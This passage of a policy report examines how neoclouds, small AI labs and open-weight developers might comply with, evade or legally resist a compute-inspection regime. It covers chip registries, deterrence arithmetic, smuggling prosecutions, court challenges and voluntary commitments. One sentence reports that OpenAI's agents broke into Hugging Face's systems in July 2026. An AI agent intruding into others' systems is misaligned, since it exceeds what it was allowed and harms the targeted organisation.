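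The drafters chose a limit of 16 H100s because a cluster that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, and because very few individuals own that many. But if the computing needed to train a model of a given capability fell threefold each year, the limit would have to drop to less than one H100 within three years to give the same assurance. The drafters therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods, which would affect universities and open-weight developers who publish their techniques.

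### Registering chips

Researchers think operators can get round limits based only on cluster size, so they favour tracking individual chips. Under a registry, the authorities would know who bought each chip, and an owner who declared fewer chips than it had bought would have to explain the difference. The size of any one cluster would matter less.

In the draft treaty, each government would have 120 days to hand over a list of its covered clusters, with chip types, quantities and serial numbers where available, and would update it at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved an AI chip, and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. For a neocloud with 1,000 GPUs, which might replace four or five a year, this would mean filling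 in a few extra forms and storing broken chips until an official came, which is much less work than hosting permanent cameras.

Under the draft, governments would not register every chip but only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and to notice when someone assembles a new cluster. The drafters mention full registration as a stricter option but leave it out, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once every cluster is on the list. Smuggled chips weaken that expectation, since they may have no honest sales record.

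Registering only new chips would be easier, because a few factories make nearly all of them, but it would leave a large existing stock unregistered. If the world's stock reached 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and grew 2.5-fold the next year, a registry opened in January 2027 would cover 75 million by December and miss 50 million. The share missed would shrink quickly after that. The treaty's drafters argue that the number missed matters more than the share, since even a small fraction of 50 million is enough for a dangerous training run. A registry of new chips would still be a good start for a regime concerned only with recent, powerful clusters.

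Barnett goes further for chips not yet sold, suggesting that governments require them to prove their location in order to work, limit direct sales to small buyers, and steer those buyers towards renting from large cloud companies. Location checks would cost small operators little once the chips supported them. A limit on sales would be far harsher, because a small neocloud's business depends on buying GPUs. It would reduce evasion mainly by reducing the number of independent owners, and would probably push universities and small laboratories that now own machines into renting.

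### When hiding would pay

An operator that cares only about money will comply if the expected penalty for hiding exceeds what it gains. The condition is:

Penalty > gain ÷ (chance of inspection × chance of detection)

Suppose a site has a 4% chance of being inspected in a given year, about the rate for ordinary chemical plants in 2015, and inspectors who visit have a 50% chance of detecting a violation. The chance of being caught that year is 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, so the penalty must be at least 50 times the gain to deter the violation.

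The penalty needed to deter a provider with 1,000 GPUs from hiding depends on how much hiding would save it. If hiding saved $1 million a year in compliance costs, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million, nearly three times the provider's yearly revenue of $18.4 million. The firm would go bankrupt before paying that much, so raising the fine beyond what it could pay would add no deterrence. If compliance cost only $55,000, the necessary penalty would be $2.75 million, which a court could collect. Lighter duties for small firms therefore reduce the incentive to cheat as well as the cost of complying.

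Confiscation may be a better penalty than a fine. A thousand H100s cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, and officials can seize them even if the company has no cash. Losing them would outweigh a gain of $1 million if the combined chance of being caught were above about 3%, and a gain of $55,000 if it were above 0.2%. Both percentages would rise as newer chips appear and the H100s lose value. The draft treaty already allows the governing council to require the surrender of AI hardware after a violation.

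The formula leaves out some consequences and motives that matter to firms. A small provider caught cheating might lose its customers, its licence or its loans, and its owner might go to prison, so it may comply even when cheating looks profitable under the formula. Some operators would also comply simply because it is the law, while others might break the rules at a loss because they object to them.

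The more serious difficulty is that the 4% chance of selection applies only to declared sites. A lottery like the OPCW's never selects an undeclared site, so no penalty is large enough to satisfy the condition. Deterring undeclared sites depends entirely on other ways of finding them.

### What raises the chance of being caught

Sales records are probably the best tool for finding clusters of modest size. The draft treaty would have authorities collect several years of these records from chip makers and from server companies such as Dell and Lenovo, and compare them with what owners declare. The drafters rate the records as very useful for finding clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more within a country, and somewhat useful below that. Universities would be the easiest to trace because authorities can readily get records of academic purchases. Chips that pass through several resellers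 are the hardest to trace because a record can go missing at each sale.

Power use mainly helps detect large sites. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about 1.5 megawatts, as many ordinary factories do. The drafters think intelligence services could probably use size, power and heat to locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, electricity bills will rarely raise suspicion, though they can support an existing one.

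Information from people becomes more important as sites get smaller. A small firm may have few, loyal employees, but its cooling technicians, electricians, hardware sellers and landlord also know about the machines. The drafters would interview these outsiders as well as employees, and give whistleblowers protected reporting channels.

Rewards could make tips more likely. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Ten per cent of a $2.75 million penalty would be $275,000, more than a year's pay for most technicians. Rewards also bring false and malicious reports, which would burden a company with six engineers more than a hyperscaler with a legal department. Inspectors should therefore check sales records before visiting a site in response to a tip.

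Combining these methods raises the chance of detection when they are independent. If sales records and tips each had a 20% chance of exposing an undeclared site in a given year, the chance of exposure by at least one would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. The penalty would then need to be only about 2.8 times the gain. The 20% figures are assumptions, and a single weak point, such as a reseller that keeps no records and employs only relatives, could defeat both methods.

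Governments can also give owners less reason to hide their chips. The draft treaty suggests buying the chips or offering cheap electricity to owners who move them to monitored sites. It describes such programmes as especially useful for clusters of 100 H100-equivalents or fewer, where searching is least productive.

### Chips diverted through small companies

American export controls provide the closest evidence of how AI companies behave when a rule blocks profitable business. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

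The Justice Department has brought several cases against small traders:

- In August 2025 prosecutors in California charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a company near Los Angeles, with sending restricted Nvidia chips to China without licences. According to the complaint, the pair founded the company soon after the licensing rules took effect.
- In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people over the export of about 400 older Nvidia chips and attempts to send newer ones. One company in the case called itself an estate agency but, according to the indictment, never dealt in property.
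- In December 2025 the department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

Only the Hao Global case had produced guilty pleas when the department announced it, and the other two began as allegations. All three cases concern companies that bought and sold chips, and none involved a provider accused of hiding a working data centre.

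The 2026 case involving the server maker Super Micro was much larger. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and the defendants conspired to send many of them on to China. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, is the case closest to a neocloud. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade US export controls. The company had split from a Chinese gaming company and bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia said it had found no sign of diversion. In November 2026, Lau, Frame and colleagues still described the claims as allegations.

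The controls mainly govern where a chip goes and who receives it, so a provider that rents chips in a third country to a Chinese customer may not be breaking any rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that officials have proposed restricting cloud services that give barred buyers the same computing power, and that the existing controls cannot prevent this. None of the four prosecutions depended on renting.

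### Small size or high profits

These cases are weak evidence that small firms are more inclined to cheat. Megaspeed was not small, since $2 billion would have bought about 64,000 H100s at 2025 prices, more than the average holding of the 15 neoclouds behind CoreWeave. The Super Micro defendants worked with one of the world's largest server makers. Several of the small companies seem to have existed mainly for the trade. They show that a smuggler can set up a company cheaply, but are little evidence of how an established provider with customers and a lease behaves. Rates of offending by firm size also cannot be calculated, because prosecutions cover only those who are caught, and a trader with a few boxes may be easier to convict than a manufacturer with good lawyers.

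High profits explain the pattern better. A buyer whom the law bars from the open market will pay extra to whoever is willing to sell, and the penalties may not be enough to deter sellers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, and wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison. If a seller's profit is 10% of the price, the maximum civil fine is 20 times the profit and deters when the chance of being caught is above 5%. If barred buyers pay so much that half the price is profit, the fine is only four times the profit, and the chance would have to be above 25%.

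An inspection regime that only required declarations would create no such buyers. Hiding would save a firm only its compliance costs, perhaps $55,000 to $1 million a year, whereas even a 10% margin on Hao Global's $160 million of chips would have been $16 million. Most missing declarations would probably come from operators that had never heard of the rule or had put off the paperwork, as happens with chemical declarations, and a reminder would get many of them to declare.

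A treaty that banned large training runs would give firms more reason to evade it, because anyone who still wanted such a run would pay well for it. The smuggling cases suggest that new companies would be set up to meet this demand, and that some larger firms would be tempted too. Bare-metal providers would be most at risk of hosting banned runs, because they cannot see their customers' work. This forecast is based on a different kind of rule, but it implies that the amount of evasion would depend more on what a regime prohibits than on how many small firms it covers.

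## Refusing inspection in court and in legislatures

Some operators will fight a rule openly instead of hiding from it. A clear recent example comes from cryptocurrency mining, where several neoclouds began. Early in 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, ordered 82 mining companies to report on their machines and electricity use. A miner and a trade association sued, and the agency withdrew the order four days later.

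### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

EIA wanted much the same information that an AI inspectorate would want in a first declaration. Each company had to give the coordinates of its sites, its electricity suppliers, and the number and computing speed of its machines, according to TheEnergyMag's *Riot, TBC Seek Court Injunction on Bitcoin Mining Survey* (2024). The companies covered included Core Scientific, whose main tenant is now CoreWeave. Answers were due on 23 February and then on the last Friday of each month.

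EIA relied on a 1974 law, passed after the oil embargo, that obliges businesses engaged in "major energy consumption" to hand over information. A company that ignored the form risked a civil penalty of up to $12,937, or a criminal fine of up to $5,000 if it did so wilfully. The Department of Energy counts each day of delay as a separate violation, so failing to respond for a month could have cost a company nearly $390,000 in civil penalties.

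The plaintiffs, the bitcoin miner Riot Platforms and the Texas Blockchain Council, objected mainly to the procedure. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants to send out a new form must normally publish a notice, take comments for 60 days and then get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It can skip the comments in an emergency, for instance if the delay is reasonably likely to cause public harm. EIA used the emergency process, and OMB approved the form within two days. Texas Blockchain Council and Riot Platforms' *Verified Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) accuses the government of sloppy process and of creating the urgency itself.

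EIA had justified its haste by saying that growing cryptocurrency mining and a cold snap might strain the electricity grid. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *Texas Blockchain Council v. Department of Energy*, the plaintiffs called this reasoning absurd and alleged that pressure from outside the agency had led to the survey, citing politicians' worries about cryptocurrency and the climate.

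A federal judge in Waco blocked the survey on the day the first answers were due. EIA had estimated that the form would take 30 minutes, and its lawyers argued that the cost of compliance was trivial. The plaintiffs said they had already spent more than 40 hours on it. After reading the form, the judge called the estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading" in the US District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024). EIA had also promised not to enforce the survey before 25 March, but the judge found this insufficient because it did not bind the other agencies in the case and did nothing to reduce the cost of complying.

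The order was due to last 14 days. It barred the government from requiring answers from Riot and the council's members, but its bans on collecting the survey's data and on sharing answers already received were not limited to them. The judge found that the plaintiffs were likely to win but did not rule that the survey was unlawful. EIA then withdrew the survey for all 82 companies. In Texas Blockchain Council and Department of Energy's *Notice of Agreement* (2024), the government promised to destroy the answers it had received, publish a new notice with 60 days for comment and pay the plaintiffs $2,199.45 for their legal expenses. EIA could still survey miners later under the ordinary procedure, and the plaintiffs could sue again.

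The lawsuit defeated a procedural shortcut but left the agency's underlying authority intact. EIA had already published a notice on 9 February, two weeks before the court's order, proposing a three-year version of the survey with public comment. Faulty procedure therefore explains the result better than the size of the firms. Riot was not especially small, since its shares trade on Nasdaq and it employed about 268 people at its Texas site, counting a subsidiary's staff. A miner with a handful of employees could hardly have prepared a federal lawsuit in the two weeks between receiving the form and the deadline, but it gained as much from the withdrawal as Riot did without paying for the lawsuit.

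### From miners to data centres

The Texas Blockchain Council was friendlier a few months later. At a discussion EIA held with the industry in July 2024, the council's president, Lee Bratcher, said miners would be open to sharing information and that a survey of data centres in general would have been better than one that singled out bitcoin, Utility Dive reported. The head of another industry group said miners still feared someone might "weaponize" the data, and a researcher at Georgia Tech wanted a university to run the survey instead. These remarks suggest the industry objected partly to how EIA had behaved, but they are not strong evidence, because a trade association risks little by sounding cooperative when its members no longer face a deadline.

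EIA has since turned to data centres in general, but much more slowly. An earlier voluntary trial drew only nine responses from 50 facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). In March 2026 the agency began three new voluntary trials in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, where it had identified 196 companies. EIA (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren in April that the trials were a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey, and that it would follow the notice-and-comment procedure this time.

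EIA proposed Form EIA-872 on 27 November. The form would go every year to each data centre whose computing equipment is designed to draw at least one megawatt, and EIA expects 1,400 responses, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). EIA estimates that responding would take 12,200 hours in total, or almost nine hours per response, at a cost of about $830 each. It would publish only aggregate figures. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the notice leaves open whether answering would be compulsory.

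At about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, one megawatt supplies roughly 670 chips, so the survey would reach neoclouds of about the same size as those covered by Washington's planned export rule, which starts at about 750 H100s. EIA would collect energy data rather than register chips, but the survey would produce the first federal list to include many small AI sites. The estimated cost per site is far below the tens of thousands of dollars that opponents of the chemical treaty predicted.

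If EIA keeps to its plan for 2027, its first national collection will come three years after the abandoned survey. The lawsuit explains only part of that delay, since the agency also chose a much wider survey and ran trials first. A similar delay would do more damage to a registry of AI chips. If the world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be more than 15 times larger after three years.

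Data centre developers in Texas answered the state's questions more readily when refusing could keep them off the electricity grid. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for large new data centres seeking to join the state's main grid until officials had audited them. The grid operator, ERCOT, sent developers more than 250 questions, including some about their finances and owners, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). An energy specialist at the University of Houston predicted that developers would find this "very, very intrusive". Many had previously ignored the state's questions about water use, but 95% of the projects answered the audit, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

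ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers to the regulator, and by 3 December only six had agreed. ERCOT thought the request for exact coordinates was part of the problem and offered to publish only the county. Confidentiality would probably be just as contentious for an AI inspectorate. The Texas audit provides little evidence about small operators, however, because it covers only projects that have requested at least 25 megawatts, enough for more than 16,000 H100s.

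When a data centre refuses to fill in a form, officials can also avoid the argument by questioning its electricity supplier. The data centre could do little to stop the supplier from answering. Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would make the Energy Information Administration (EIA) add computing sites to Form 861, an existing survey of utilities, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The federal energy regulator has also approved a plan for utilities to report customers that use 50 megawatts or more.

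### The right to refuse an inspector

The dispute over the miners concerned a form, but an official who wants to enter a building in the United States faces a stronger legal obstacle, because the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes. The leading case began in 1975, when Ferrol Barlow, who ran a small electrical and plumbing business in Idaho, turned away a federal workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to do so.

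Barlow's victory was narrow because the Court did not require the inspector to suspect him of anything. An agency can get an administrative warrant by showing a judge that it chose the business under a general, neutral plan, such as one that spreads inspections across an industry. A police search normally requires evidence of a crime.

The US Congress made the same distinction in the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government must obtain an administrative warrant. If it refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, meaning evidence that would lead a reasonable person to suspect a violation.

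The OPCW's weighted lottery looks neutral enough to support an administrative warrant, because officials cannot single out a plant out of spite. An AI inspectorate's lottery for small sites would probably be neutral enough too, and a neocloud that refused inspection would delay it by only a few days. A warrant would be harder to get under the Uppsala proposal, which would send inspectors to a small data centre mainly after an anomaly in its monitoring data. A judge might well ask whether an odd pattern in electricity use was enough to justify a warrant. Permanent cameras would be harder still to justify, because an administrative warrant normally authorises a particular visit.

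In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule under which hotel keepers could be jailed for refusing to show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court did so because the rule did not allow precompliance review, in which a neutral official reviews the demand before the person refusing it faces punishment. A cloud provider's customer list closely resembles a hotel register, so a law that punished a provider for refusing to hand over the list on the spot would be vulnerable, but it would probably survive if it let the provider go to a judge first.

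The government can search without a warrant in a few industries it has long regulated closely. In *Patel* the Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car scrapyard. Data centres have no comparable history of regulation. Congress could require licences for large AI sites and argue that their owners had accepted inspection as a condition, but a court would be unlikely to accept that argument quickly for an industry that had previously operated without them.

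European companies have less room to refuse entry to inspectors. In competition cases, the European Commission can order an inspection of business premises by its own decision and fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for refusing. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but it normally has to let the officials in first. Some countries require a judge's approval before police force an entry. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so for a laboratory with €10 million in revenue the maximum exceeds a year's revenue. The Act's powers would not apply to a neocloud that only rents out machines.

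The right to refuse inspection is of limited use to a small American firm, because a lawyer's fee may exceed the cost of a one-day visit and the inspectors will usually return with a warrant. It is more useful to a firm whose customers care about confidentiality, because the firm can tell them that it gave up their records only when a judge required it. The right also encourages negotiation, since an inspectorate that wants to avoid a court hearing for each visit has to agree with firms in advance on what its inspectors may see.

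### Checking foreign cloud customers

In January 2024, the month EIA rushed out its survey, the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for the cloud industry. The department followed the ordinary procedure and gave the public three months to comment. American providers would have to verify their foreign customers' identities, make their foreign resellers do the same and certify every year that they had a working system for doing so. They would also have to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

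The proposal did not exempt small providers, though Commerce allowed providers to adapt their procedures to their size and type of business. A company could avoid the identity checks by running an approved programme to deter abuse of its service, but a hyperscaler with a security department could set one up far more easily than a firm with 20 employees.

The rule's burden on a provider would depend more on how it rents out its GPUs than on how many it owns. A neocloud that rents whole clusters to five customers on yearly contracts already knows who they are, because it has negotiated with them and probably checked their credit. A smaller provider that lets anyone with a payment card rent one GPU for an hour might have thousands of foreign customers and know little about any of them. It would also lose more business, since a customer who dislikes showing a passport can switch to a foreign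 provider within minutes. The case for lighter duties is therefore stronger for very small rentals than for small companies, because a firm of any size could host a large training run.

Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the AI order that had called for reports on large training runs, but an earlier order, from January 2021, which had called for the identity checks, remained in force. The customer checks that the US government is now preparing are part of export control and would apply to data centres abroad, so a provider whose GPUs are all in the United States would not face them.

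Small providers therefore got a long delay without winning a lawsuit. Their objections may have slowed the work, but the change of president explains the outcome at least as well. No procedural mistake comparable to EIA's blocked the proposal, and the lack of a size exemption did not kill it while the administration that wrote it was in office. This case is poor evidence that small companies can defeat a well-prepared rule by resisting it.

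### Little Tech and exemptions by size

Small AI companies have gained more from legislatures than from the courts. In July 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a political programme for what it called "Little Tech". The firm argued that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to start-ups, and that large companies could use regulation to keep smaller rivals out. Opponents of the chemical treaty had made the same argument about small manufacturers in 1997.

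The campaign's first big target was a California bill known as SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would also have required cloud providers running clusters of about 100,000 H100s or more to identify customers who rented enough computing to train such a model, and to be able to shut their work down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his reasons was that it exempted smaller, specialised models, which he said might prove just as dangerous, although that exemption was meant to protect small developers.

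California's replacement, signed a year later, dropped the duties on cluster operators and kept the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, but the amended act uses California's revenue test. The change helps laboratories that have a great deal of investors' money but few sales. Such firms are "little" only by revenue, and they are the kind that venture capital funds invest in.

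Large companies helped start-ups to bring about these changes. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, helped to launch a political fund with more than $100 million in 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of its main backers. Large companies gain from a campaign in the name of small ones if it weakens a law for everybody, but not if it wins an exemption that leaves them as the only firms under inspection. The alliance may therefore not last once a bill with a high threshold looks certain to pass.

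Size thresholds also predate the campaign. President Biden's October 2023 order applied only to very large models and clusters, because its drafters were worried about the most capable systems. The lobbying probably influenced where legislators set the threshold, and whether they based it on spending or revenue, more than it influenced their decision to have one.

Bills written by supporters of regulation contain exemptions too. Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán, both Democrats, want to require yearly environmental reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts, enough power for about 33,000 H100s, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). An operator that failed to report would have a chance to correct the failure and would face a penalty only after six months. The Senate's 2024 version would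 have set up a voluntary system open to anyone, so the new bill is stricter but covers fewer operators.

Neoclouds have had little reason to join the court and legislative fights over inspection, because the state laws regulate developers. They are absent from the White House accord of September 2026, but no one has shown that the government invited them, so their absence is not evidence of opposition. But a regime that inspected buildings and counted chips would make neoclouds its main subjects after the hyperscalers, though a revenue threshold of $500 million would exempt all but the largest.

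A high threshold would probably make an AI inspection law much easier to pass. The American small-business lobby dropped its worries about the chemical treaty once it decided that the treaty would not reach its members. But if better training methods later forced the government to lower the threshold, firms that had grown up outside the regime would have customers, investors and trade associations ready to defend their exemption. Congress could reduce that risk by writing a schedule for lowering the threshold into the original law, while most of the companies it would eventually reach were still too small to organise against it.

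## Smaller laboratories and open-weight developers

Neoclouds have had little reason to fight AI laws in their own name, but developers who publish their weights have been more vocal. On 24 July, 25 companies and groups asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Meta, the French laboratory Mistral, Hugging Face (the main website for sharing models) and Reflection AI, an American start-up that raised $2 billion in 2025 to build open models. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The later signatories include two small developers, Nous Research and Prime Intellect, and several neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda.

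The letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The signatories were therefore arguing against a ban, and they did not discuss inspectors. How they would respond to inspectors has to be predicted from their general arguments and from what they did about earlier promises.

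The Chinese developers whose open models compete most closely with American ones (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu) did not sign, which is unsurprising for a letter about American leadership. Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle that publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, did not sign either, but that doesn't mean it favours restrictions. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on Ai2's models, co-wrote an essay against them a month earlier.

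### Objections of principle and the best replies

In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) make the familiar argument that regulation protects incumbents. They call Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and open models the only counterweight for start-ups, universities and businesses that want an alternative. Inspection costs give their argument some support, because a fixed compliance cost takes a far larger share of a small firm's revenue.

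But that is a reason to lighten the duties of small firms, and it applies less to a visit or a test that the inspectorate pays for. The large companies have also behaved less predictably than the argument implies. OpenAI and Google were missing from the first version of the letter, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* counted them among the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown. Both signed within days. Anthropic did not sign, though it said it had never advocated a ban, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

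The incumbents' interests show more clearly in the dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal research technique but accept that some ways of extracting value from closed models are unlawful. A small laboratory saves a great deal of computing by learning from a stronger model, so a broad rule against distillation would probably hurt it more than an inspection would. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

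Independent testing could lead to more open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes letting the leading laboratories cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Small developers would gain better models to build on, but little from the antitrust protection.

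Many open-weight developers would say that they are already open to inspection. Lambert and Xu argue that more engineers can find and fix faults in a model anyone can examine. The July signatories make the same case and add that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety non-profit, replied that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

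Outsiders can learn a lot about how a published model behaves. They can learn much less about how the developer made it, because weights do not show what data went into the training, how much computing it took or which stronger models the developer has kept back. Ai2 publishes its training data, but most open-weight developers do not. The comparison with open-source software also fails when someone finds a flaw, because most users of a program want to install the maintainers' fix, whereas people who want a model's help to write malware will keep the old copy.

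American developers can also argue that publishing weights is a form of speech, though this argument does not appear in the July letter. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require speakers to get official permission before publishing. The best reply is that nobody reads a file of billions of numbers to learn its author's ideas, and the same court accepted that judges should consider what code does as well as what it expresses when they weigh a regulation. Courts have hardly considered whether the First Amendment protects weights. An inspectorate that could only test a model and publish the results would be much easier to defend in court than one that could forbid the model's release.

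Scientists similarly claim that research depends on open publication. Lambert and Xu trace open source back to universities for this reason. But biologists have accepted some review before publication. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of two studies in which researchers had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The board changed its advice the following March, after the researchers revised their papers, and both appeared in 2012. The advice was not binding, and the review delayed the work by months.

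Open-weight developers have less reason than closed ones to fear that inspectors would leak their secrets. A laboratory that plans to publish its weights next month loses little if an inspector sees them today, while a leak could destroy a company whose business depends on keeping them private. The open developer's sensitive material is its training data and methods. A record of the data could reveal that a model learned from a competitor's outputs, or from books the developer had no right to copy, so the developers most worried about inspection might be those with a legal problem unrelated to safety. Inspectors could limit the risk by agreeing beforehand what they will see, as they do at chemical plants. They would rarely need the data to test a finished model.

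Slater (2026) makes a more practical complaint in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, arguing that safety bills tend to assume one company builds a product and controls what happens to it afterwards. In open development nobody has that control, so a duty to monitor every user would be impossible to meet. In recent California debates, open-source developers explained such mismatches to legislators and won changes. Slater adds that this takes legal and technical expertise, which many small groups lack. An inspection law would need the same attention, especially to who is responsible for a model that several unrelated groups have modified.

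### What smaller firms did with their promises

Developers' conduct under voluntary commitments is better evidence than their letters. The most detailed study is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies promised the White House to test their models, protect their weights, report on risks and take other safety measures. Wang and her colleagues turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence.

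The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%, and Apple, which joined in July 2024, scored 13.3%. These scores do not simply follow company size. The first group includes Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but the second includes Nvidia, IBM and Salesforce, and Apple is one of the largest companies in the world.

Size made little difference among companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for advanced AI safety. Four comparatively small ones (Cohere, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI) averaged 38%, and the six larger ones averaged about 40%. The Forum's six members averaged 74.4%. They include Anthropic, which was far smaller than Amazon or Meta but scored higher than both. Belonging to a group that writes guidance on keeping such promises seems to matter more than headcount, though companies that already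 took the promises seriously may also have been more likely to join.

The scores measure what companies disclose, which makes them a weak guide to small firms. Most of the promises did not require companies to publish evidence, and a laboratory with no policy team may do the work without writing it up. Some indicators also fit some firms badly. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made neither. Eleven scored zero for protecting model weights, including Cohere, Stability AI, Nvidia and Meta. An inspectorate would face the same problem when a small firm does more than it can document.

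At the Seoul summit of May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise, and four more joined later. Each would publish a framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would avoid them. By March 2025 twelve of the twenty had done so, and the record did differ by firm size. Five of the seven large established companies had published a framework, all but IBM and Samsung. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had too, although xAI's was a draft. Of the smaller laboratories, Cohere and the coding start-up Magic had kept the promise, while Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had not.

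Some of those laboratories may have published frameworks since. According to The Next Web, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published one for GLM-5.2 when it released the model in June 2026. It was a listed company by then, so a lack of staff would not be a good excuse.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models attracted more small firms. The code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet the AI Act's binding rules. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) now lists 21 full signatories. Seven are large companies or leading laboratories, and the other 14 are mostly smaller firms, such as Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Pleias and LINAGORA. At least one small firm, Accexible, was on an earlier version of the list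 but is no longer there. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signing the EU code of practice benefits small firms. The European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, as its *General FAQ* explains, and a firm that opts out of a chapter loses that advantage for the duties in it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines for firms that joined. Signing also adds few obligations, because the safety chapter concerns only the few developers of the most advanced models. Most small signatories have in effect agreed to fill in a documentation form and adopt a copyright policy, which the law largely requires of them anyway.

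Open-weight developers have even fewer obligations under the AI Act itself. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence does not have to write the technical documentation that other developers must keep for regulators and business customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

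The Commission's guidelines also deny the exemption to developers whose licences restrict who may use the model. Meta's Llama licences, for example, have required very large companies to ask for permission. A small laboratory with an unrestricted licence therefore has fewer duties than Meta. Meta had the staff to fulfil its duties but declined to sign the code.

A developer can publish its weights and disclose little else. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing, models and users. In its December 2025 edition, the average fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, and two much smaller firms that sell to businesses, Writer and AI21 Labs, came next with 72 and 66. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Mistral 18, though all three had published weights. The high scores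 may have more to do with business customers asking for documents before they buy than with company size or openness.

The table sets these commitments beside the July letter. It also covers the White House accord of September 2026.

| Developer | July 2026 letter | EU code | Seoul promise of a safety framework | White House accord |
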